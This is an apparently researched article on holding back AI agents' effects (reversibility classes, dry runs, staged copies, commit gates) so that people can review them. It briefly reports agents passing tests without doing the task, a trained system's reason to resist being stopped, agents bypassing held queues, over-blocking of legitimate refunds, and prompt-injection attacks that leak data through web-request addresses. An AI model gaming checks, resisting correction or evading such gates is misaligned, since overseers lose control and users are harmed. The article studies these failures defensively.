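# Making AI Agents' Actions Inspectable Before They Become Irreversible

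## Why long AI tasks are hard to check, and what holding back effects changes

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. People use agents to edit files, update database records, make card payments and email other people. If someone checks this work only after the agent has finished, they may find a mistake that nobody can undo. Software engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents, and they built trial runs that change nothing, working copies, saved states and gates that hold a change until someone approves it. The same mechanisms can let people inspect an agent's work before it becomes final.

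### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Ordinary software, called a scaffold, turns some of that text into action. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to a program or service, for instance to search a folder, change a database entry or send an email. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before making its next request. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

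Many tool calls only read data, but others have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own memory. The model requests each effect, such as a database write or an email, and other software carries it out. Every way of holding effects back intervenes between the request and the action.

### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The predicted chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)), where t is the human time and a and b come from the fit. The 50% time horizon is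 the value of t at which this chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't directly measure how long an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a model released two and a half months after the record holder reached about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, provides the newest measurement, using a suite with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which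 credits the news outlet The Information, the result was that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon figure itself. Most human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. Equal multiples also do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier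 for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's original tasks are also better defined than most work, with clear instructions and success that a program can test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with records of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. People still delegate longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By either set of figures, agents fail at a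 good share of the jobs they get that last several hours or more, and someone has to find out which ones failed.

### An example: 2,000 accounts, 140 refunds and the emails

Suppose a company finds 2,000 duplicate customer accounts, created by people who signed up twice. It tells an agent to merge each duplicate into the account the customer uses, refund 140 card charges that customers seem to have paid twice, and email the customers about the changes. The work involves the company's database, an outside payment provider and a mail service.

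The company can stage the merge by having the agent do all of it on a copy of the database, leaving the real one unchanged. It can compensate for a mistaken refund by charging the customer again, though this would involve fees, staff time and probably some complaints. It cannot recall an email once it has been sent.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so by its definition this is hardly a long task. It still produces thousands of effects. Checkers can therefore fail to keep up with a task because it has too many effects, or because it is hard to follow how each step led to the next. Much office work will have both problems.

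### Why a check at the end comes too late

Suppose the agent treats accounts with the same name and address as duplicates. A father and son, both named Peter Lang, live at the same address and pay for separate subscriptions. The agent merges their accounts, mistakes the son's payment for a double charge, refunds it, and emails the father that his account is now in order. One bad match has produced a wrong effect in each system. The agent's closing message correctly reports 2,000 merges, 140 refunds and all emails sent.

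A reviewer who looks at the finished work is unlikely to catch a wrong merge. If the agent gets 99.9% of merges right and its errors are independent, it will make an average of two wrong merges in 2,000, and the chance that it makes none is about one in seven. If there are two, a reviewer who opens 50 merged accounts at random has about a 5% chance of seeing either one. Even then, the account may look normal, because the merge removed the record that showed there were two Peter Langs.

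The end state reveals even less when each step depends on earlier ones. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The final code does not contain that history, and the full log may be too long to read carefully. Automatic tests help, but an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task. METR chose tasks that a program can score, yet it still searches for runs where this happened, and several people review the suspicious ones. It also found that agents' results drop substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Agents' work also tends to be weaker where no automatic test exists. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use, and Faisal reports that none was good enough.

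Some harm also shows up late. Peter Lang the younger may not notice anything wrong until his subscription lapses a month later. The company may still have a snapshot, a saved copy of the database that it can restore, from the night before the merge. It could easily have reversed the merge on the first evening, but restoring the snapshot now would erase a month of genuine orders.

Each email was final as soon as the agent sent it. An audit five minutes after the agent finished could find every mistake and still leave the wrong messages in people's inboxes. Because agents work faster than people, a reviewer who checks only occasionally will often arrive after the agent has sent the last email.

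### Following instructions, and checking that it happened

Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, gives a more general reason to check early. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd (2025) expects developers of the first artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability, to rely on it to follow instructions. But training also rewards other things, such as solving hard problems and refusing harmful requests, so a model may fail to follow an instruction at a critical moment. Herd's intuition is that even one failure in a thousand, the error rate assumed above for the merges, is far too many for safety. Herd suggests instructing the system to "do what I mean and check". A good employee does this with an unfamiliar assignment by repeating back what they have understood and what they plan to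 do. Herd would also have the system predict the likely results of a major request before carrying it out, and thinks this useful but not foolproof. One weakness is that the same model makes the prediction and takes the action, so an agent that mistakes the two Peter Langs for one person will predict a correct merge. Herd also argues that a system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist being stopped or redirected. An agent that is supposed to follow instructions should therefore be trusted only as far as its compliance can be checked, and some of those checks have to happen outside the agent and before its effects are final.

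### What a database transaction does

Databases have long solved a small version of this problem with transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that the database treats as one. To merge two customer accounts, for example, a program moves the orders, copies the newer address, adds up the loyalty points and deletes the duplicate. It opens a transaction and makes these changes one by one, while other users normally still see the old records. If everything works, the program commits the transaction, and all the changes take effect together. If something fails halfway, the database discards all the changes, so no customer ends up with orders in one account and points in another.

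Just before the commit, the work is complete and can be inspected, but it has not yet affected anyone. In an ordinary program, this interval lasts a fraction of a second. Holding back an agent's effects extends the interval so that a reviewer has time to inspect the work.

In agent work, as in databases, the commit is the moment a held or provisional effect becomes final. A review point is any point before the commit when a person or program checks pending effects. The point of no return is the step after which nobody can undo an effect or repair the damage at an acceptable cost. An email reaches both the commit and the point of no return when it is sent. The merge may not reach the point of no return until weeks after the commit, depending on how many new orders customers place in the meantime.

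A database transaction can undo only changes made within that database. The company can discard a half-finished merge, but it cannot roll back a refund already sent to the card network or a message already delivered to another firm's mail server. An agent whose task involves such outside systems needs some other safeguard for each one.

### How holding effects back lowers the stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, the system's average behaviour matters, over a period long enough for people to notice bad decisions and retrain it. Christiano introduced the idea to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing sudden catastrophe.

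Formally, suppose a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, assuming that every later decision is a good one. Let k be the number of decisions made before what people learn from one decision can correct later ones. Christiano's goal is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before it can be corrected, is small compared with everything at stake.

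During a task like merging customer accounts, a reviewer corrects the agent by discarding an effect and changing the instructions, without retraining the model, so Christiano's guarantee about long-run averages does not carry over. The product ρk is still useful as a rough measure of exposure. If the average charge is $60 and the company checks only at the end, the agent can wrongly refund up to $8,400. Reviewing after every 20 refunds lowers k and limits wrongful refunds to $1,200 before each check. Holding the refunds in a queue lowers ρ as well, since discarding a wrong one takes a minute of someone's time. No later payment can undo a sent email, so holding the emails is the main way to lower ρ for them.

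Much of the risk then moves to the commit. A manager who releases all 140 refunds with one click is making an $8,400 decision, and holding the refunds back has only provided a chance to review them first. How useful that is depends on whether the pending effects are in a form a person can judge and whether the person actually reviews them. The agent must also be unable to undermine or bypass the arrangement. Christiano's low-stakes setting assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the process that corrects them, and a queue of unsent emails gives no protection if the agent can reach the mail server another way.

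Christiano also warns that low stakes per decision do not make a situation safe, because things can get worse through a thousand small changes, each of which people fail to understand. Two thousand merges that each look reasonable would fit that description. Some decisions also give no feedback until years later, long after any practical review point.

### The order of the mechanisms

The first step is to sort actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible, because the choice of mechanism depends on the type. Dry runs come next, since they show what an action would change without changing it. Staged copies let the agent do the actual work where it can't yet cause harm, and a study of 290 reports of file damage gives an idea of what happens without them. Rollback and compensation deal with effects that were not held back. Commit gates hold actions that no one can undo until a person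 decides whether to release them, and approval statistics indicate how carefully people decide. Gradual release and cancellation windows limit the damage from a wrong approval. One needs to consider all of these mechanisms to work out where reviews belong, how much they reduce speed and capability, and how much of a long task they make checkable.

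## Which actions can be undone

A program that guards an agent's tool calls has to classify each call, before it runs, by how fully its effects can be undone. Database engineers worked out a simpler version of this classification decades ago.

### Gray's three kinds of action

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides the actions in a database transaction into three kinds, according to what must happen to them if the transaction fails. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, "need not be undone or redone". A protected action, such as an ordinary change to a database record, "can and must be undone or redone". A real action "cannot be undone" once it is done. Gray's examples of real actions are operating cash dispensers, moving airplane wings and committing the transaction itself.

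The database logs the old and new values for each protected change, and it can use the old value to reverse the change. It cannot use the log to reverse a real action, such as paying out cash, so it first records the action and performs it only when the transaction commits. It numbers the waiting actions so that it does not pay out the same cash twice if it crashes and restarts partway through.

Gray also described a case outside these three kinds. A travel agent books flights, cars and hotels with separate companies, and each company treats its booking as final. If the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent cannot erase the bookings and has to cancel them with new transactions, which Gray calls compensating transactions. An AI agent that works across a database, a payment provider and a mail service is in much the same position.

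### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Gray could assume that programmers knew what each operation did. But an AI agent may have hundreds of tools that strangers wrote, so someone has to declare how far each tool's effects can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a shared set of labels for this, the Reversibility Classes. It applies them to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to programs, called servers, that offer tools. The examples below come from a server for Git, which keeps the version history of a set of files, and one for SQLite, a small database.

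| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Show the changes waiting to go into the next Git version | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact prior state | Save a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
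| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clear the changes waiting to go into the next Git version | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Run a query that overwrites database records | Never act without authorization |

Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave an empty bookkeeping table behind. Clearing Git's staged changes is R3 because the staged version of a file may differ from the one on disk, and adding the file again stages the version on disk. R3 also covers changes to passwords, access rights and the availability of a service. The query tool is R4 because it commits each change before it returns, which leaves no open transaction to roll back.

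An action counts as R1 only if it meets three conditions. First, someone must have recorded the full prior state, in a version history or in a copy made before the call. Second, the principal, meaning the person or program whose authority is in question, must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent that has permission to delete customers but not to create them fails the second condition, even if a log records every deleted customer in full.

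The classes apply only to calls that work as requested, so they do not cover faulty tools. They also do not measure severity, since a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

### Why the same tool can change class

A tool's class often depends on its arguments, the details the agent fills in when it makes the call. For example, a file editor may have a preview mode that changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi first class each tool by the broadest effect it can have, then apply rules that lower the class for narrowly described kinds of call. If no rule fits, the call keeps its original class. Any call to an unknown tool is classed as R4.

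These rules have to recognise a safe form of the call, not just look for dangerous words. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can run a function that writes. During Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI assistant recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page, missing an option that makes the tool write its results to a file. They ran 738 checks on the rules, and the software gave the expected class every time. However, the expected classes came from the same rules, so this shows only that the software follows them.

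Whether an action can be undone also depends on the surrounding system. A company that copies a private file before every edit can lower that edit to R1, provided it declares what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. Waghmare and Sufi's software must receive confirmation of the copy before the call goes ahead; otherwise, the edit keeps its original class. Restoring the file does not reverse a payment or an automatic process that the edit set off. The software checks the declaration but does not make the backup, and it cannot tell whether the backup is complete. Their recovery experiments also found one case in which the standard undo for saving a version in Git fails.

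No setting can lower the class of a disclosure, because a disclosure changes what someone else knows. The sender can delete the message or restore the database from a backup, but the reader still remembers the content and may have kept a copy. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the service has a delete button. They make an exception for incidental notifications, so if closing a support ticket automatically notifies the customer, they classify the call by whether someone can reopen the ticket. A stricter reviewer could reasonably put this call in R4.

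*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction is enough for an email with the wrong date. In the running example, though, a wrong email may tell Peter Lang the father about a payment his son made. A correction can explain the mistake, but the father will still know about the payment. A gate usually cannot distinguish these two kinds of email in advance, so R4 is the safer label for both.

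### How far the labels can be trusted

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers. They rated 333 R0 (changes nothing), 31 R1 (exactly restorable), 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). So by their labels, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible, and about 15% are exactly restorable. The labels are drafts that they wrote with AI assistance, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

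To check the draft labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. This was hardly an independent check, since Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, and these proved harder to label. Sufi agreed with 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels, but with only one of 31 R1 labels. If the sample had the same mix of classes as the registry, the match rate would be about 74% instead of 51%.

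The R1 result is still the most worrying, because R1 is the only class in which the policy lets an agent change something without asking. Sufi would have required approval for 30 of those 31 tools. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which are two of the conditions for R1. People seem able to agree on which tools only read and which do permanent damage, but they agree much less on whether an undo will work.

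Many tools already carry labels from their makers. MCP has optional hints for whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive and whether it deals with an open-ended outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, other open-world tools R4, remaining destructive tools R3 and all others R1. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had a converted hint that differed from the draft label. These included all 13 compensable tools, because the hints cannot express compensation.

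For 61 tools, the difference between the hints and the draft labels changed whether the agent would have to ask. The hints would have let 20 tools run that the draft labels would stop, and ten of those had read-only hints and an R4 draft label. The hints would have stopped the other 41, which the draft labels would let run. Because some of the draft labels are unreliable, these disagreements don't prove that the hints are wrong.

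Hints are also often missing. In a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools on public servers, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 26% had no hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Treating every unlabelled tool as R4 is cautious, but it makes the agent ask permission even for harmless lookups. A hint also has no effect unless the agent's software reads it. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI reads hints, but the MCP adapters of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, do not.

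### Testing the classes on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether a gate that uses the classes would stop the right actions. They took 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted each point where the gate would have asked a person for approval. Of the runs, 1,112 came from τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer-service requests. The other 1,046 came from AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads.

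The gate included a session guard. Once the agent had read any data, the guard raised to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations were on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi compared the gate with a simpler rule that requires approval before every write and never before a read, and with a rule that requires approval only before high-severity actions.

The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could connect the attack to a particular action.

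| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard stopped 11 more attack actions than the write rule with only nine more approval points, and both triggered about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run. All 11 depended on how the guard treats web requests. Fetching a page reads data, but it also sends the page's address to an outside server, and an agent can put private data in that address. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, the guard stopped 18 attack actions, the same number as the write rule.

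The result is therefore a good reason to treat web requests as possible leaks, but it does not show that the gate would prevent attacks in general. Nobody paused these runs, so we can't know whether a person would have refused the attack or whether the agent would have found another route. The comparison also excludes the 18 successful attacks that nobody could connect to an action. The runs come from a single, fairly old model and use the benchmarks' own tools, which the researchers had to fit to the classes by hand.

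The five classes also failed to reduce the number of approvals in ordinary work. A gate that recognises restorable changes can let them through without approval, but few changes qualified. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy before every eligible file change, this removed one approval point across the 1,209 ordinary runs.

### Searching for an undo before the call

A fixed label can be wrong in a particular situation. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a way to undo each change when the agent proposes it. A person first lists, for each tool that changes something, which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR reads the current state of the database, searches the list for a sequence of undo steps, and scores that sequence.

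Each entry in the list has a weight w between 0 and 1, which reflects its author's confidence in it. A step with an exact inverse scores w. If the inverse works only under some condition, the step scores w when the condition currently holds and 0 when it doesn't. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. Steps that use something up for good or affect the outside world score 0. A sequence π is only as good as its weakest step u:

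φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in π

POLAR rejects the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. A compensating step with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81, so it just passes.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, scored from 0 to 1. Average scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. On retail tasks, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times because these actions affect the outside world, even though the customer may want a return.

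It is also unclear whether searching for an undo helped. In one test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, and POLAR blocked almost every change because the airline list contains none. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. The gain may simply come from stopping a weak model from making changes. Task scores also do not measure prevented harm, and POLAR never tests the undo sequence it finds.

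Unlike a fixed label, the answer takes the current state into account and identifies the step that blocks recovery. The retail results suggest using that answer to decide which calls to hold for a person to review. Refusing those calls outright makes the agent useless for a good deal of legitimate work.

### A reversibility ratio for a whole task

Zhai and colleagues apply the idea to a whole task. They divide tools into four classes: I for tools that change nothing, R for reversible, K for compensable and X for irreversible. The reversibility ratio of a task T is

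ρ(T) = |{a ∈ A_T : class(a) ∈ {I, R}}| / |A_T|

where A_T is the set of tools available for the task. It is the share of tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. Suppose the company's agent has five tools, which look up accounts, look up payments, merge accounts, issue refunds and send emails. If the company can exactly undo a merge, the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6.

The ratio is meant to predict how well an agent can adapt when the user changes the instructions mid-task. If a compensable action conflicts with the new instructions, someone has to pay for the compensation. If an irreversible action conflicts with them, the agent can no longer satisfy them in full. A more capable model doesn't remove either limit, because the agent has already taken the action. These limits follow directly from the definitions.

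Zhai and colleagues also state that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with an unavoidable cost, or 40 in every 100 in the example. But the ratio depends on which tools an agent has, not on how often it uses them. An agent that makes 10,000 lookups and sends one email has the same ratio as an agent that uses the same tools to email every customer. A company can use the ratio to see before work starts that a task includes irreversible actions, but not to predict how many the agent will take.

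### How often agents take irreversible actions

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to run Claude models in their own software. Claude judged each call from its context, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

This share of calls is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi label R4. The two figures are compatible because one counts calls and the other counts tools, and an agent can read hundreds of files for every email it sends. A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that makes 200 calls would have about an 80% chance of making at least one. In practice they probably cluster, with none in many coding tasks and thousands in a mass mailing.

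The estimate has several weaknesses. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's judgement, which they validated on internal data where they could. Claude saw single calls rather than whole tasks, and it could not tell a real financial trade from a simulated one. Sampling by call gives extra weight to long programming jobs with many file edits, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample. An agent that does office work could easily have a higher share.

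The share may also have grown since the sample, which ends in early 2026. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 MCP tools, in which tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. This suggests that agents spend less of their time just reading, but it does not give a new figure for irreversible calls, because many such changes can be undone.

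### The merge, the refunds and the emails

If the company's agent merges accounts on the live database with a general query tool, each merge starts as R4. The company can lower it to R1 by first saving both original accounts and making sure the agent's principal has permission to restore them. The merge stays R1 only until an outsider sees or uses the combined account. This may not matter much for most customers, since both accounts were theirs. In the Langs' case, the merge stops being R1 when the father logs in and sees his son's orders, because he will still have seen them even if the company separates the accounts again. On a staged copy that no customer can open, a merge stays restorable for as long as the company needs to check it.

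The refunds are R2 if the company can charge the cards again and has accepted the cost of doing so. Other schemes are stricter. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes all movement of funds as irreversible, and Zhai and colleagues class settled transactions the same way. They have a point, because a card may have expired or a customer may dispute the new charge. The company then needs someone else's cooperation to recover the money, which makes the refund R3. The company could let the agent issue small R2 refunds from a pre-approved budget, but it would have to approve each R3 refund.

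The emails are R4, and Gray's treatment of real actions fits them well. The agent can draft all the emails while it works, since drafts are easy to delete, and the company can send them after checking the merges and refunds they describe.

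## Dry runs and previews

A dry run reports what an action would change without carrying it out. It uses the proposed action and the system's current state to list the expected changes for a person or program to inspect. The list's reliability depends on whether the target system works out the changes by its own rules, a model predicts them, or the agent writes down what it intends to do.

### Letting the target system work out the change

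Terraform is HashiCorp's program for managing servers, networks and other cloud resources. Users write a file describing the resources they want. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the file, and lists the actions that would make the two match. Terraform doesn't change the resources until someone runs a second command, apply.

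A Terraform plan lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, with the values it would set. Some values are missing because the provider assigns them only when it creates the resource. In a sample plan from HashiCorp, the identifier of a new resource appears as "known after apply". If step five of an agent's task needs an identifier that step four creates, the dry run can't get past step four.

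Terraform usually has to query the real services to compute a plan, which exposes errors that checking the file alone would miss. *TerraProbe* (2026) tested 96 repairs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made to Terraform files. Terraform's structural check passed 87 of them, but only 38 produced a successful plan. A plan can still miss problems that appear only when the provider makes the changes. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a file that passes a syntax check but names an outdated machine image, so it fails when the provider tries to create the machine.

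Terraform also has rules for how closely results must match the plan, but HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors* describes an exception. Terraform uses plug-ins to communicate with each provider, and if a plug-in built with an older toolkit changes a value unexpectedly, Terraform often only writes a warning to a log that most users never turn on. The rules also don't measure how often results match the plan.

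Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, includes more of the real process in its preview. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server handles a dry-run request like any other, except that it doesn't store the result. It fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through admission controllers, programs that can alter or reject it. It then returns the finished object, including any changes those programs made. A successful dry run shows that the server would have accepted the request at that moment, but not that the software would then start and run properly.

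Some of those controllers may have side effects, such as updating a record of a team's quota usage. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, requires outside controllers to declare that they support dry runs. If a controller that handles the request has not done so, the server rejects the dry run, because the preview could otherwise change something.

A program can preview a database change by making it inside a transaction and then cancelling the transaction. For the account merge, the program would open a transaction, merge two accounts, record every affected row before and after, and roll everything back. The preview of the database's own records is close to exact because the database runs the real statements and any triggers (small programs it starts automatically when data changes). However, the preview can miss errors if the database postpones certain checks until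 commit, and the rollback can't undo a request that a trigger has already sent to an outside service. The transaction can also block other users from changing the same rows, so the program should save its record of the changes and cancel within seconds instead of waiting for a reviewer. The general query tool from the previous section can't support this kind of preview if it commits each change before it returns.

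A dry run also has to leave the system unchanged, which is easier to test. Waghmare and Sufi ran two previews of file edits, and neither changed a byte of the file. Two trials on one tool are very little evidence about other tools.

### Letting a model predict the result

Many services offer no dry run, so developers have used models to simulate those services. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, used an emulated sandbox to look for risky actions by agents. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), a more recent benchmark, gives its emulator the tool's specification, the agent's arguments, an invented state of the world, the conversation so far and any errors it should simulate. The emulator returns a result in the tool's usual format and updates the invented state, without issuing a real refund or sending a real email.

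Simulating a tool's replies is a good way to find out how an agent reacts to a plausible reply, but the real service may reply differently. To reduce this difference, *Firefly* (2026) replays recorded replies where it can and has a model fill in others. In its evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent were byte-for-byte copies of real ones, though a recorded reply may be out of date. For a fair comparison, the simulator and the real tool must start from the same state, or the simulator can fail just because its data lacks a particular customer. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reconstructs that state from each real record before it compares them.

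A related approach predicts the result of each action just before a live agent takes it. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) generates the screen that would follow each of several possible actions in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, and the agent chooses one of those actions. For phones, *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read the current screen and the proposed tap, describe the likely next state and label the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label stops the task. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 83.2% for people and about 50% for guessing. Each prediction took roughly 1.7 seconds.

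Recognising danger was harder. In a test on recorded runs, the reported rates imply that the model caught about 81 of 102 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 41 of 102 safe ones. It could see each run in full, so it may well be less accurate when predicting harm one step ahead.

Predictions get much worse when the agent can't see the important changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two laptops or similar assets to an employee. The first assignment takes the employee over three assets, so a workflow lowers their security clearance. This triggers a second workflow, which removes assets the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The agent sees only confirmation that its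 calls succeeded.

Gupta and colleagues asked models to predict every database change that a series of calls would cause. A prediction counted as correct only if it had the right table, column, old value and new value. They scored the overlap as

overlap = |predicted ∩ real| / |predicted ∪ real|

so a model that predicts six changes when ten occur, and gets three right, scores 3/13, or 23%. They also gave agents tasks with rules to follow, first showing them only the tools' replies and then adding a log of the real database changes.

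| Model | Average overlap | All changes predicted exactly | Tasks completed within the rules, tool replies only | Tasks completed within the rules, with change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 18% | 5.4% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 8.6% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 8.1% | 4% | 30% |

These models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. They had the table layouts and some examples, but not the workflows. Even a very good model can't reliably predict the effect of a rule it has never seen. Every agent did better with the log, though most tasks still failed. These results favour generating previews by running the company's real rules over having a model predict their effects.

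It may also matter which model makes the prediction. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave three models 1,590 decisions in a text-based household game, each with four possible actions. The models chose the best action 8 to 11 percentage points more often when shown the true result of each action, while seeing their own predictions changed that rate by −1.2 to +0.1 points. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. It chose the best action 5 points more often when a larger model wrote the predictions.

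Over whole games, however, one model's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% when it predicted results before acting, even though only about a third of the objects it expected were there. Notes that just repeated what it had seen earlier gave two thirds of that gain. Writing a prediction seems to help an agent use what it already knows. But a reviewer needs a preview to show facts that the agent may have got wrong.

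Agents also make poor use of optional simulators. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents rarely consult one, and that some override its prediction with their own reasoning. If a company wants a prediction before every risky call, the software around the agent should request it automatically.

### Letting the agent write a plan

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode. The agent reads the relevant files, then writes down which ones it intends to change and how, and the developer can revise the plan before approving it. This catches misunderstandings early, but it doesn't test whether the plan would work. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) includes one software practitioner's account of a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki.

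Felder and colleagues tested whether a plan's format changes how people review it. Sixteen developers reviewed plans in the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, and in the researchers' own system, Waypoint, which lists assumptions and acceptance criteria as separate, editable items. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. The developers also reported feeling more in control, but their reviews took longer.

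However carefully someone reviews a plan, the agent can still depart from it during the work. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan, which came from the agent's developers, had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues scored compliance as

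PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

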